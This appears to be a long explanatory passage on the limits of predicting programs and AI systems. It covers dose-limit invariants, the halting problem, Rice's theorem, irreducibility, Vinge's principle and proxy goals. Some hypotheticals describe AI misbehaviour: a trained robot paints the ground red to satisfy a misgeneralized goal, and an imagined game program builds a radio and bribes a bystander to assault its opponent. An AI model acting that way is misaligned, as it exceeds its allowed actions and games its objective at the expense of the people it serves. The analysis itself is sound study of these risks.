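Suppose that 80 per cent of the drug in the body is still there a day later. If L(n) is the load in milligrams just after the dose on day n, and d(n) is that dose, then

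L(n) = 0.8 × L(n − 1) + d(n).

A patient who gets 10 mg every day has a load of 10 mg on the first day, 18 on the second, 24.4 on the third and 29.5 on the fourth. The load keeps rising towards

10 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + …) = 10 / (1 − 0.8) = 50 mg.

By day 30 the patient's body contains 49.9 mg of the drug, although no dose has exceeded 10 mg. If the drug is toxic above 40 mg, the patient passes that level on the eighth day, because the limit applies to each dose and not to the total in the body.

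Once the designer thinks to ask about the load, the dose limit lets her prove that the load can never exceed 50 mg. The proof uses an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every permitted step keeps true. The patient starts with no drug in the body, so the load is below 50 mg. If the load is at most 50 mg after one dose, at most 40 mg remains the next day, and the new dose adds at most 10 mg, so the load is again at most 50 mg. The same reasoning applies to every later dose.

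This proof covers all 1.15 × 10^18 sequences without predicting any dose. It also doesn't depend on the rules, so it would still hold if a colleague replaced all of them. For a rule base like XCON's, where half the rules changed each year, this would be a great advantage over a guarantee derived from the rules.

Wright and colleagues built restrictions of this kind into PROSE, a program that configured telephone equipment for AT&T. Two kinds of circuit pack shared the seven slots in one type of shelf, so the program limited the number of one kind to seven minus the number of the other. It flagged any request that broke such a limit. The team wrote the product knowledge in a simple language, without negation or a true "or", partly to keep the checking manageable. The restrictions ruled out impossible shelves, but one product still had perhaps 100,000 or more possible configurations.

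Designers can't always get such guarantees automatically. Rice's theorem, which the next section explains, rules out a general method for settling every such question for every program. But the dosing program is simple enough for its designer to do the proof by hand.

Suppose she now decides that 50 mg is too much and adds a safeguard. The program will keep a running estimate of the load, and if the recommended dose would raise that estimate above 40 mg, the program will instead give the largest permitted dose that doesn't. This gives her a new invariant, that the estimated load never exceeds 40 mg.

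It also has an effect she may not expect. Consider a patient whose findings call for 10 mg every day. For seven days the program gives 10 mg, and the load reaches 39.5 mg. On the eighth day 31.6 mg remains, so another 10 mg would be too much, and the program gives 5 mg. On the ninth day 29.3 mg remains, and 10 mg is allowed again. The program then alternates between 5 and 10 mg for as long as the findings stay the same. Nobody wrote a rule for alternating doses, and a nurse who saw the chart might well think the program was faulty. The designer could have worked this out by hand in a few minutes, but only if she had thought to follow one patient past the first week.

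### What the proof assumes

Rovatsos names three ways to anticipate an AI system's behaviour: mathematical analysis, observation and inspection of its internal models. Analysis gives the firmest results, but he points out that how far they hold depends on how the designer formulated the property being analysed and what she assumed.

In the dosing example, the property only sets an upper limit. A program that gave nobody any drug would satisfy it, and so would one that gave the right dose to the wrong patients. If the designer wants every patient with a severe infection to get at least 5 mg, she has to state that requirement separately, and rule 2 already violates that requirement.

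Her assumptions matter even more. Some patients clear the drug slowly. If 90 per cent remains each day instead of 80, the load in a patient on 10 mg a day passes 50 mg on the seventh day and can approach 100 mg. The new safeguard would not prevent the overdose, because it is based on the same 80 per cent figure. For this patient, the alternating doses would raise the real load towards 76 mg while the program's estimate never went above 40 mg.

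The assumed starting amount can also be wrong. A patient who arrives from another ward with 60 mg already in the body will have 58 mg after a first dose of 10 mg. The proof is still valid, but it doesn't apply to this patient.

Rovatsos thinks gaps like these are unavoidable, because a designer who includes some variables in a model always leaves others out. His model of the safe, for example, leaves out whether it contains money. Adding variables would make the model more faithful but also larger and harder to analyse. McDermott made a similar choice with R1. He at first treated the room as indefinitely long and had the program lay the cabinets out in a straight line, so it couldn't calculate the exact length of some cables. This was reasonable while Digital used R1 in the factories, where nobody had information about the customer's room, but not once the company planned to use it in sales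 offices.

### Actions the designer did not count

The designer was also wrong about the program's options. It can print one of four doses whenever someone runs it, not only once a day as she assumed. If one nurse runs it in the morning and another in the evening, the patient may get 10 mg twice. Neither recommendation exceeds the limit, but with doses 12 hours apart the load can approach 95 mg, even if the patient clears the drug at the normal rate.

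The program also prints questions, which the designer may not have thought of as actions affecting the patient. If a physician withholds the drug until the laboratory can answer one, the question has the same effect as a dose of 0 mg. An action can also affect the people who receive it in ways the designer didn't expect. McDermott built R1 partly to add missing components to incomplete orders, which made up about a fifth of the total. In July 1980 a factory manager complained about these additions. The factory assembled what the customer had ordered and asked the customer about anything missing, so it couldn't use diagrams that included parts nobody had ordered. McDermott says the complaint came as something of a shock. R1 was doing what he had designed it to do, but he had misjudged what the factory needed.

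The set of options can also grow without any change to the program. At first a human supervisor checked R1's diagrams before technicians used them, so R1 in effect only made proposals. The dosing program also only makes proposals as long as a nurse reads the screen and decides what to give. If the hospital connects it to an infusion pump, the same instruction that used to print "10 mg" now delivers 10 mg. A program that can run commands on a computer can have many more options than its designers intended, as in the 2026 incidents with AI agents that a later section describes.

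For the dosing program, the designer can close most of this gap by moving the limit from the program to the pump. If the pump delivers no more than 10 mg in any 24 hours, the 50 mg proof holds again for a patient who clears the drug normally, however often the nurses run the program. The proof still doesn't cover tablets that somebody gives by hand.

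## What computability theory says about predicting programs

The designer of the dosing program worked out her own proof that the drug in a patient's body would never exceed 50 mg. She might prefer to use a checker that takes any program and any limit and reports whether the program keeps to the limit. Mathematicians proved in the twentieth century that nobody can write such a checker, but this doesn't rule out a designer knowing what her own program will do.

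### The halting problem

Some programs finish, or halt, and others run forever. A program that counts from 1 to 10 halts, while one that keeps adding 1 to a number with no instruction to stop does not. The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will halt on that input.

Understanding a program is not always enough to settle this kind of question. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) describes a program that searches ever larger numbers for twin primes (primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13) and prints a digit whenever it finds a pair. A student could follow every line, but as of 2024 nobody had proved whether twin primes ever run out, so nobody knew whether the program would keep printing digits forever.

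The proof that no checker can settle every case is short. Suppose somebody has written a checker that takes a program p and an input x, always finishes, and always correctly prints "halts" or "runs forever". A program is a piece of text, so one program can be the input to another, or even to itself. Now write a new program, q, which works like this:

1. It takes the text of a program p as its input.
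2. It runs the checker to find out whether p halts when p's input is its own text.
3. If the checker prints "halts", q goes into an endless loop.
4. If the checker prints "runs forever", q halts at once.

These steps are ordinary programming, so anyone who had the checker could write q. When q is given its own text as input, it loops forever if the checker prints "halts" for this case, and halts if the checker prints "runs forever". The checker is wrong either way, so no checker can be right every time.

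In his 1936 paper, Turing proved that no method can tell, for every program, whether it will ever print a given symbol. Textbooks often credit the same paper with the halting theorem, but Hamkins and Nenu point out that the word "halt" doesn't appear in it and that Turing designed his machines to run forever. In 1952, Stephen Kleene published the argument about a program that runs on itself, and Martin Davis named the halting problem in a 1958 book. The halting and printing problems are equally hard, and the printing problem is closer to what the designer of a dosing program wants to know.

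The theorem rules out a single method that always finishes and is right about every program, but it doesn't rule out knowing what a particular program will do. For any one program and input, either a method that always prints "halts" or one that always prints "runs forever" will be right, though it can be hard to know which. "Undecidable" in this sense therefore describes a whole class of questions, not any single question.

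Even q can be easy to predict. Suppose a weaker checker is never wrong but sometimes runs forever without printing an answer. When q runs on its own text, either answer from this checker would be wrong, so it prints nothing and q waits forever. Anyone who knows that the checker is never wrong can work out that q doesn't halt, and could add this case to the checker. But the improved checker would have its own q, and a later section explains why no one can list all the hard cases in advance.

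### From halting to other behaviour

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem that extends this result to almost any question about a program's behaviour. The dose limit shows how the extension works.

Suppose a checker could tell, for any program, whether it ever prints a dose above 10 mg. For any program p and input x, we can write a dosing program t that first runs p on x, ignores the result, and then prints 20 mg. This program prints 20 mg for every patient if p halts on x, and prints nothing if p runs forever. So t prints a dose above 10 mg exactly when p halts on x, and the checker could be used to solve the halting problem. Since no program can solve the halting problem, the checker cannot exist.

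The same argument works for any behavioural property that some programs have and others lack. A program that runs forever and prints nothing either has the property, as with the dose limit, or lacks it. Let b be a program for which the opposite is true. Now let t run p on x and then do whatever b does. Whether t has the property depends on whether p halts on x, so a method that decided the property for every program would again solve the halting problem.

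Rice's theorem covers only properties that depend on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, notes that it does not cover questions about a program's description, such as whether the description has at most 100 states. A designer can therefore use a checker that scans her program's text to confirm that it prints only four fixed doses, all within the 10 mg limit. Such a checker would never approve a program that breaks the limit, but it would have to reject some harmless programs, such as one that calculates doses from body weight and happens never to exceed 10 mg.

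Finding a fault is also easier than ruling one out. If some input makes a program break the limit, a computer can find it by testing more inputs in each round and running the program longer on each input. But if the program never breaks the limit and there are infinitely many possible inputs, the search runs forever without confirming that the program always stays within the limit.

### Finite machines, time limits and restricted programs

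These proofs assume that a program can use unlimited memory, which no real computer has. Suppose a deterministic machine has N possible states and receives no new input. Within N steps it must either halt or return to an earlier state, after which it will repeat the same cycle forever. So a checker with enough memory and time can determine whether the machine halts by following it for N steps.

N is usually enormous. A memory of one million bits, far less than a phone has, can be in 2^1,000,000 states, a number with 301,030 digits. Checking every case soon becomes impractical even for the dosing program, although the designer's invariant covers both 30 and 60 days in a few lines. A computer that checked a billion dose sequences a second would need about 37 years for the 4^30 sequences possible in 30 days, and about 4 × 10^19 years for those possible in 60 days.

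Gumbau Mezquita makes a similar point more formally. Checking one finite system is possible, but in the worst case it is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Gumbau Mezquita calls this obstacle insurmountable, which is a little too strong. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for such problems, but nobody has proved it. The designer's actual system may also be nothing like the worst case.

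The preprint's other argument uses a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. For any program, a logician can write a sentence that describes a complete run, with its starting state, permitted steps and final halt. A halting run uses finite time and memory, so the sentence is true in some finite structure exactly when the program halts. It follows that no method can decide, for every such sentence, whether it is true in all finite structures. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that an exhaustive check of a system that can rewrite itself covers only its present version, and that no general method can extend the check to whatever version comes next.

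This seems right about exhaustive checks, but a designer needs to prove only one claim about her program, and she may be able to choose which. If the 50 mg limit is built into the pump, her proof of that limit covers every future version of the dosing program under the same assumptions as before, provided no version can change the pump.

A designer can also stop every run after a fixed number of steps, say 1,000. Every run then ends, so she can find out what the program does for any one patient by running it. But the limit doesn't show whether a stopped run would never have finished or just needed more time. *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten, 2011) describes using a limit of 1,000 steps with some very small Turing machines, which are simple devices that read and write symbols on an unlimited tape. One machine with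 only three internal states needed 894,481,409 steps to halt.

The designer must also decide what the program does when it reaches its time limit. A blank screen may delay the drug, just as an unanswered question can. She can be sure that the program will stop, but she may not know for how many patients it will run out of time.

A third option is to write only programs that she can prove things about. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that no method can check whether an arbitrary AI model's outputs meet a given standard. They propose building models from a finite set of operations already proven to meet that standard, and requiring every model to halt.

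Requiring programs to halt does not by itself make it possible to check whether they stay within the dose limit. Consider a program that takes a number n, runs p on x for n steps, and prints 20 mg if p has finished by then and 5 mg if it hasn't. This program halts for every n. But it prints 20 mg for some n if and only if p halts on x, so no general method can tell whether programs of this kind ever exceed the limit. If n could take only 4,096 values, a computer could try them all. With unlimited inputs, the proposal by Melo and colleagues has to rely mainly on the proven operations.

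Restricting programs in this way also has a cost, which one can prove with a trick much like the one behind q. Take any programming language in which every program halts, and suppose a computer can list those of its programs that turn one whole number into another as p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on. Now define

d(n) = pₙ(n) + 1.

A computer can always calculate d(n) by finding the nth program, running it on n and adding 1. But d differs from p₁ when n is 1, from p₂ when n is 2, and so on, so no program in the language calculates it. Every such language leaves out some calculation that always finishes.

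Few hospitals would need d, but restrictions that exclude it can also exclude something they do need. Suppose an expert system's rules can only add facts from a fixed list, never withdraw them, and no rule fires twice on the same facts. The program must eventually stop because it runs out of facts to add. But if the laboratory corrects a result during the consultation, the program can't withdraw the conclusions it reached from the old one.

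### Computational irreducibility

Often a designer only wants to know what a program will do at a particular step. She can always find out by running it that far, but finding out sooner would be more useful. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can get its result with substantially less work than running it.

His best-known example is Rule 30. It starts with a row of cells, one black and the rest white, and produces each new row from the row above. If a cell and its right-hand neighbour are both white, then in the next row the cell takes its left-hand neighbour's colour. Otherwise it takes the opposite of that colour. With 1 for black and 0 for white, and the white cells at either side left out, the first five rows are 1, 111, 11001, 1101111 and 110010001.

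A similar rule, Rule 158, gives 1, 111, 11101, 1110011 and 111011101, and it has a shortcut. If the single black cell is row 0, every later even-numbered row is 1110 repeated, followed by a 1. Row 1,000,000 is therefore 500,000 copies of 1110 followed by a 1. Running the rule that far would take about a trillion cell updates, though the row has only about two million cells. Zenil and colleagues report that no comparable shortcut is known for Rule 30. Still, anyone can predict that both end cells of Rule 30's row 1,000,000 will be black, because the rule adds a black cell at each end at every step.

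Irreducibility is hard to define precisely. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, start from the idea that the only way to reach step n is to go through all the earlier steps. This is too strict, because a program might calculate a slightly altered version of every step and correct only the last one. It would never produce the real earlier steps, but it wouldn't have found a shortcut either.

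They also reject tests that look at each row separately. One test is whether a row needs a longer program to describe it than its row number does. A system that adds one black cell at each end passes this test, although it is easy to predict. Another test is how much computation the shortest program for a row needs. This doesn't work for processes whose only results are 0 and 1, since a very short program can print either. The definition has to concern a single program that gives the right answer for every n.

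In their final definition, a system is irreducible if every program that computes row n for all n must write down stand-ins for rows 1, 2, 3 and so on along the way, in order. Some fixed program must be able to turn each stand-in into the real row quickly. If T(n) is the time that the most efficient step-by-step simulation takes to reach row n, the conversion time F(n) must become negligible beside the average time per row:

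F(n) / (T(n)/n) → 0 as n grows.

From this they prove that no program can be faster than the best simulation of an irreducible system by more than a constant factor. By definition, any program that computes every row writes down stand-ins for the real rows. Converting each stand-in into the real row as it appears takes negligible extra time and produces a step-by-step simulation, which can't be faster than the best one. So the original program can't have been much faster either.

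The definition may still be too strict for Rule 30. Row n has 2n + 1 cells and the average time per row is roughly proportional to n, so a conversion has time to change only a tiny fraction of the cells. If a program stored every row with black and white swapped, and swapped them back only at the end, the conversion would need to change every cell. Taken literally, the definition would classify Rule 30 as reducible because of this program, even though it saves no work. A looser time limit would avoid this, but the proof relies on the strict one.

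### What people have proved about irreducibility

Zwirn and Delahaye cite a theorem that certain functions take more than about n² steps to compute, whatever program one uses, although a program can compute them in about n² log² n steps. They also show that nobody can greatly speed up a universal machine, which can run any other machine's program, so no general method can make every program much faster.

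Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110, a relative of Rule 30, can carry out any computation. Some questions about its long-run behaviour are therefore undecidable, but this doesn't rule out a shortcut for computing its millionth row. Zwirn and Delahaye list both rules as open cases, along with functions such as n! and the nth prime number. Wolfram's claim that most systems with complicated behaviour are irreducible is a conjecture.

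Zenil and colleagues looked for shortcuts by experiment. They ran all 2,985,984 machines with three states and two symbols on 21 inputs each. Some machines halted within the time limit on only some inputs, so the researchers used a sequence-finding function in Mathematica to guess the missing results. They tested this method on 1,684 machines and counted a prediction as correct only if it gave the right output, running time and amount of tape. In the first round, the function made wrong predictions for 45 machines and missed values for another 108. After the researchers improved the method and ran the machines for longer, they still could not correctly predict all the results for eight machines, or 0.47 per cent.

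All eight produced outputs that grew extremely fast. The software's failure doesn't prove that they have no shortcut, because it could find only the kinds of formula it was built to look for. The researchers' choice of notation also mattered. One machine printed the binary numbers 1, 10, 101, 1010 and so on, a pattern that is easy to continue, but in decimal they become 1, 2, 5, 10, which looks less regular.

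A formula that fits many results can be wrong about the next. For one machine with four states, the software's list of running times was right for the first 16 inputs. For the 17th, it gave 45,925 steps, but the machine took 43,739. The list was right again for the 18th. A designer who checked only the first 16 inputs would have missed the error.

*Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) objects that irreducibility depends on the level of description. Its example is air in a room, where the molecules move in hopelessly complicated ways but a simple law relates pressure, volume and temperature. Zenil and colleagues describe similar work by Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, who replaced groups of cells with single cells and found that some apparently irreducible systems became predictable at the coarser scale. The method doesn't seem to help much with Rule 30. Even where it works, it predicts only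 the coarser behavior. A hospital that can forecast its total drug use for the month, for example, still doesn't know what dose a particular patient will get tomorrow.

### Irreducibility and chaos

In a chaotic system, the obstacle to prediction is imprecise knowledge of the starting state. A standard example repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). A small error roughly doubles at each step, on average. If two starting values differ by one millionth, the results will usually be unrelated after about 20 steps, because 2^20 is about a million. Measuring the starting value ten times more precisely extends the prediction by only three or four steps.

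Rule 30 starts from a single black cell, which is known exactly, so better measurement would not help predict later rows. Finding row 1,000,000 takes either computing time or a shortcut that nobody has found.

Chaos doesn't even require that there be no shortcut. If one writes the starting value as x₀ = sin²θ, the value after n steps is

xₙ = sin²(2ⁿθ).

This formula goes straight to step n. It doesn't rescue the forecast, because it multiplies any error in θ by 2ⁿ.

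An expert system's starting state is usually exact once someone enters the facts of the case. The designer may not know those facts beforehand, but this is ordinary ignorance of the input and doesn't require chaos or irreducibility.

### A theorem about autonomous agents

Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, argues that every autonomous system is unpredictable from outside, because some question about its future behaviour is undecidable. If this were right, a designer would lose some foresight whenever she made a system autonomous. Azadi defines an agent as autonomous if its internal state does not depend only on its current inputs, its actions come partly from its own internal logic, and it both reads from and writes to its environment.

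The dosing program with the 40 mg safeguard meets all three conditions. It keeps a running estimate of the drug in the patient's body, chooses a dose from that estimate and its rules, and reads findings and prints doses. If it rounds the estimate to a tenth of a milligram and the nurse always enters the findings in the same order, there are 401 possible estimates and 4,096 possible sets of findings, or 1,642,496 combinations. An ordinary computer can check them all and determine whether the program will ever reach any given state. So Azadi's definition doesn't imply the conclusion.

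The undecidability comes from a premise Azadi adds in the proof, that the agent can achieve arbitrary goals. One possible goal is to imitate a universal machine, and an agent that can do this can carry out any computation. The conclusion then follows almost immediately, since the halting problem applies to any system that can run every program. Azadi claims in the proof that the three conditions make this imitation possible, but they require only that the agent have some internal logic, which doesn't imply that it could have any possible logic.

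The step from undecidability to irreducibility also has problems. Azadi considers the set of starting states from which a question about the agent is undecidable, but this set is empty. For any one starting state the answer is either yes or no, so one of the two trivial methods, always answering yes or always answering no, gives it. Azadi also treats the irreducibility of Rule 110 as established, but Cook proved only that the rule can carry out any computation.

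Azadi's formal definition of irreducibility doesn't work either. It requires the shortest program that produces a process's result from its input to have about as many symbols as the process takes steps. But the process's own program already does this, and its length stays the same however long it runs. The condition can therefore hold only for processes that always finish within some fixed number of steps, which are the least plausible candidates for irreducibility.

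The theorem doesn't apply to finite agents in finite environments. Azadi's first lemma states that questions about finite machines are decidable, and the paper acknowledges that its framework often assumes unlimited resources. In the proof, the agent uses its environment as an endless tape. A finite agent with an endless notebook could carry out any computation, just as the finite control unit of a Turing machine does with its tape. But in a million steps it could write on about a million pages at most, and a designer with a copy of the agent and its environment could run the copy to find out what it would write.

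## Predicting a system that is better at its task than its designer

A designer who has no copy of a program to run must rely on her own reasoning to predict what it will do. Even if undecidability and computational irreducibility pose no obstacle, her reasoning may fail because the program is better at its task than she is. Ashby argued in 1952 that a chess machine could outplay its designer, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match, which none of its programmers could have done.

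Arbital was a website about mathematics and AI alignment (making AI systems do what people want), and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote much of its alignment material. Its article *Vinge's Principle* states that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. If a programmer of the chess computer Deep Blue always knew where it would move, she could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves herself. She can't play that well, so she doesn't always know where it will move.

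The principle is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes his account of trying to write a story similar to one about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write such a story. An author can easily call a character a genius, but she has to think of the character's clever ideas herself.

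As Yudkowsky describes in *Vingean reflection*, Deep Blue's programmers decided to run it without knowing its moves or Kasparov's replies. They had reasoned about how it searched through possible continuations, and had good grounds to believe that it would try to win and would be good at it. This is an example of Vingean uncertainty, which means being unsure of a skilled agent's next action but confident of the outcome it will bring about.

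### Rich domains and tic-tac-toe

AISafety.info's *What is Vinge's principle?* calls a domain "rich" for a given level of intelligence if perfect decisions are impossible at that level. This can be because there are too many strategies to search, as in chess, or because people don't know enough about the domain to set firm bounds on what anyone could achieve in it, as in geopolitics. Any domain in which people keep discovering better strategies, such as medicine, is rich.

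Tic-tac-toe is not a rich domain. Two players can fill the nine squares in at most 9! = 362,880 orders, and most adults who have played a few games know how to avoid losing. A superintelligent opponent could only draw against such a player, because there is no undiscovered strategy to find. Vinge's Principle therefore doesn't apply to tic-tac-toe.

She may still be unable to name its next move. On an empty board, all nine squares lead to a draw if both sides then play perfectly, so she can't work out which square her opponent will take just from knowing that it is perfect. If the nine seem equally likely, her uncertainty is log₂ 9 ≈ 3.2 bits. But this uncertainty comes from the choice between equally good moves, and a designer can remove it by reading the code that makes the choice.

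Yudkowsky (2015) adds in *Cognitive uncontainability* that tic-tac-toe is this simple only while the program can't affect anything else. He imagines a program that turns some of its transistors into a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent. This is far-fetched, but the designer of the dosing program made a similar mistake when she counted four doses and forgot that nurses could run it twice a day.

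### Uncertain moves and a confident forecast

Suppose Deep Blue plays a club player, and at each of its 40 turns the designer can narrow its move down to five that seem equally likely. Even if she sees each of the opponent's replies before guessing again, she will name all 40 moves correctly with probability

(1/5)^40 ≈ 1.1 × 10^-28.

Her uncertainty about the whole sequence is 40 × log₂ 5 ≈ 93 bits, as much as for 93 tosses of a fair coin. She should expect to get about eight of the 40 moves right. Yet she may reasonably be 99 per cent sure that Deep Blue will win, and her uncertainty about whether it will is only

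−0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.08 bits.

Arbital compares Deep Blue with an imaginary player, RandomBlue, which chooses each move at random using the designer's own probabilities, in this case evenly among the five moves she thinks likely. Her uncertainty about its moves would again be 93 bits, but she would be foolish to give it a 99 per cent chance of winning.

To see why, suppose that one of the five moves at each turn is a blunder that loses the game, and that she can't tell which one. RandomBlue avoids the blunder on all 40 turns with probability 0.8^40 ≈ 0.00013, or about 1 in 7,500. Deep Blue searches far enough ahead to recognise the blunder each time.

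The designer can make the same forecast of two players' moves but different forecasts of the result, even though the moves determine the result. She can't work out which sequences of moves end in a win, so what she knows about how each player chooses its moves affects her forecast of the result separately. A logically omniscient designer would know which sequences win, so the same forecast of the moves would always give her the same forecast of the result. She would also stop giving Deep Blue's blunders one chance in five.

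It also affects what she should conclude from a surprising move. Deep Blue plays the move that gets the highest score in its search. If it plays a move she thought was poor, it has probably found something she missed, and she should think its opponent's position is worse than she had supposed. If RandomBlue plays the same move, the move is probably as poor as it looked. This assumes that Deep Blue is working properly, and a programmer who suspected a bug might draw the opposite conclusion.

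In his 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky asks what it means to believe that Kasparov is better at chess than an ordinary grandmaster. He can predict either player's move only by looking for the best move himself, so his guess is the same for both. The belief changes only his forecast of who will win.

One reader objected that a pinball's path is also hard to predict, though everyone knows the ball will end up in the hole at the bottom. Another replied that the probabilities of the individual bounces are enough to work out where the ball will end up, but that predicting the outcome of Kasparov's game requires knowing that he is trying to win, as well as the probabilities of the individual moves.

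A third reader's example, a thermostat, is harder to distinguish from Kasparov. Someone who sets it to 20°C can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. Knowing how often the heating runs wouldn't be enough to predict the temperature, because the same hours of heating at random times could leave the room cold on a frosty night. But a thermostat is no cleverer than its designer, so a system can combine unpredictable steps with a predictable result just by adjusting its actions to circumstances that nobody can foresee. Superior skill is another reason the steps are hard to predict.

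### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turns Vinge's Principle into a proof about superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person. The proof has four steps:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. She can then make the same decisions herself.
3. This makes her as smart as the superintelligence.
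4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

The second step is fairly safe in chess, since anyone who knows the right move in time can play it. But a person may be able to copy a decision that she could not have found. Suppose a chess program takes its first ten moves from a stored list. A designer who has read the list can predict these moves and play them without knowing why they are good. Once her opponent does something the list doesn't cover, she has to rely on her own ability. She is as good as the program only if she can predict its moves without help in every position she might meet.

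Yampolskiy's proof does not mention whether the person predicting the system has help from a machine. A reader of Arbital's page asks whether a person could do all of Deep Blue's calculations on paper. Suppose a chess program examines 100 million positions a second for three minutes before each move. A person who needed one minute for each position would take about 34,000 years to work out one move. A fast enough computer could give her the answer in time, but it wouldn't make her any smarter. Together they would play as well as the program, which is consistent with the definition of superintelligence because it compares the system with unaided people. Arbital's page specifies that the designer loses the ability to predict the moves "without machine aid", and Yampolskiy's proof needs the same condition.

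Whether running a copy of the program counts as prediction depends on why the designer wants to predict it. Running a copy gives her little insight into why the program chose a move, and she can't run it on Kasparov's reply until he has made it. But if she only wants to check each action before it takes effect, a copy is enough, provided it receives the same inputs and finishes in time.

The conclusion is also weaker than it sounds. Yampolskiy claims that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict a smarter system's specific actions, and the title of a later version of the paper refers to "all actions". One wrong prediction in a million would make this true. Suppose a designer has a 90 per cent chance of correctly predicting each of a system's 40 moves in a game, independently of the others. She will get all 40 right in only 0.9^40 ≈ 1.5 per cent of games, although she misses only four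 moves per game on average. Most people would call her a good predictor, but the moves she misses may be the ones that decide the game.

People can predict some of the moves of much stronger players. *Four Data Science Curveballs*, a set of slides from the University at Buffalo, describes chess programs as vastly stronger than all human players, but assesses people partly by how often they play the program's first choice. The measure would be useless if people almost never did. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical prediction can do better than chance.

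He also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that surprise is proportional to the gap in intelligence between the predictor and the system. This can't be right in general. A program that picks at random among 30 legal moves plays terribly, yet the designer's uncertainty about each of its moves is 4.9 bits, compared with 2.3 for Deep Blue in the earlier example. Yudkowsky points out that a system less capable than a person may still be unpredictable if it searches among options that people find hard to handle.

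The proof treats "smarter" as a single scale, which doesn't suit a program like Deep Blue. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* calls such chess programs a prime example of narrow AI, or AI limited to a particular kind of task. Deep Blue outperformed people at chess, but that didn't make it better than them at anything else. If a hospital program schedules operations better than its designer but chooses drugs worse than she does, Yampolskiy's argument gives no reason why she couldn't predict which drugs it will choose.

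### What a forecast of the outcome leaves out

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines visiting an unfamiliar city and having a friend drive him to the airport. He can't predict a single turn, but he is confident that they will arrive because he knows that the friend wants him to catch his flight, knows the city and plans well enough to get there. If the friend secretly wanted him to stay another week, the same skill would make him more likely to miss the flight.

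Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal because they wrote the code that scored positions and searched for moves. In an essay on AI safety, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that designers can't usually rely on such knowledge. They argue that if a system's goal is only a summary of what it tends to do, nobody can know the goal without already being able to predict the behaviour. In this sense of "goal", one could say that a rabbit wants carrots simply because it tends to eat them.

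If a system acquired its goal in training, its designer may be wrong about what that goal is. The paper gives the example of a robot that seems to learn to find a red square in a labyrinth. Once it has access to red paint, it paints the ground red, because it had actually learned to prefer red ground. The paper grants that designers would avoid this problem if they knew the goal from having written it directly into the system, but describes this as a fantasy for the kinds of AI most likely to become generally intelligent.

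Their charge of circularity seems hasty. Arbital suggests inferring a system's goal from the results of its past actions and expecting similar results in future. Someone who has watched a chess program win 50 games can reasonably expect it to win the next one, even if she has never seen its code. She could be wrong if the next game is unlike the others, but any prediction from experience carries that risk.

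Even when the designer knows the system's goal, that goal may not cover everything she cares about. AISafety.info's *What is Vingean uncertainty?* warns that people who can predict a superintelligence's success still won't be able to predict its side effects. Suppose a hospital program clears infections much better than any physician, and its designer is 99 per cent sure that it will clear a particular patient's infection. If its goal doesn't mention the patient's kidneys, she can't infer from its likely success whether the treatment will damage them. This problem is easy to overlook with Deep Blue, because only the result of a chess game counts, not the pawns lost along the way.

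The designer can still rule out some actions. Yudkowsky notes that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but she knows that it won't reach out and knock over the board. Yampolskiy quotes a similar argument that people understand chemistry well enough to be confident that no agent, however smart, could turn lead into gold with chemical reactions.

Such limits are only as reliable as the designer's knowledge of the domain. In Yudkowsky's example, someone in the eleventh century would understand how river water could cool a house. But she wouldn't recognise a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution, because she wouldn't know the facts that make it work. A designer might likewise ignore one of a program's options because she doesn't know what it can achieve.

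### Whether prediction must become more exact

The forum essay *Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* argues that designers need more accurate predictions as systems become more capable. It begins with its own version of Yampolskiy's proof. A more intelligent agent has a better model of its environment, so a less intelligent predictor would have to capture that model with a worse one, which is a contradiction according to the essay.

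The essay questions whether a less intelligent predictor would have a faster or simpler model, because more intelligent agents have usually been under more pressure to be fast and simple too, and artificial neural networks already run much faster than human thought. But a predictor may not need the agent's whole model. A patient who knows far less medicine than her surgeon can still predict that he will wash his hands before operating.

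The essay says that designers who can't predict a system's actions must predict its goal, and must do so more accurately the more capable the system is. A system's goal is usually a proxy for what the designer wants and leaves something out. The essay cites a 2021 result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that, under plausible assumptions, pursuing a fixed proxy far enough can leave people worse off without limit. A more capable system is more likely to pursue its proxy that far.

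Wiener's bottle factory can illustrate this. Suppose the program makes as many bottles as it can, and x is the number it makes, in thousands a day. The owner gains x from sales but loses e × x² on storage, where e is the size of a cost that the designer left out of the goal. The owner's net gain is

x − e × x²,

which is positive only if e is less than 1/x. A program that can make 10 thousand bottles a day leaves him better off if e is below 0.1. For a program that can make 1,000 thousand, e has to be below 0.001. Making the program a hundred times more capable has reduced the error the designer can afford by a factor of a hundred.

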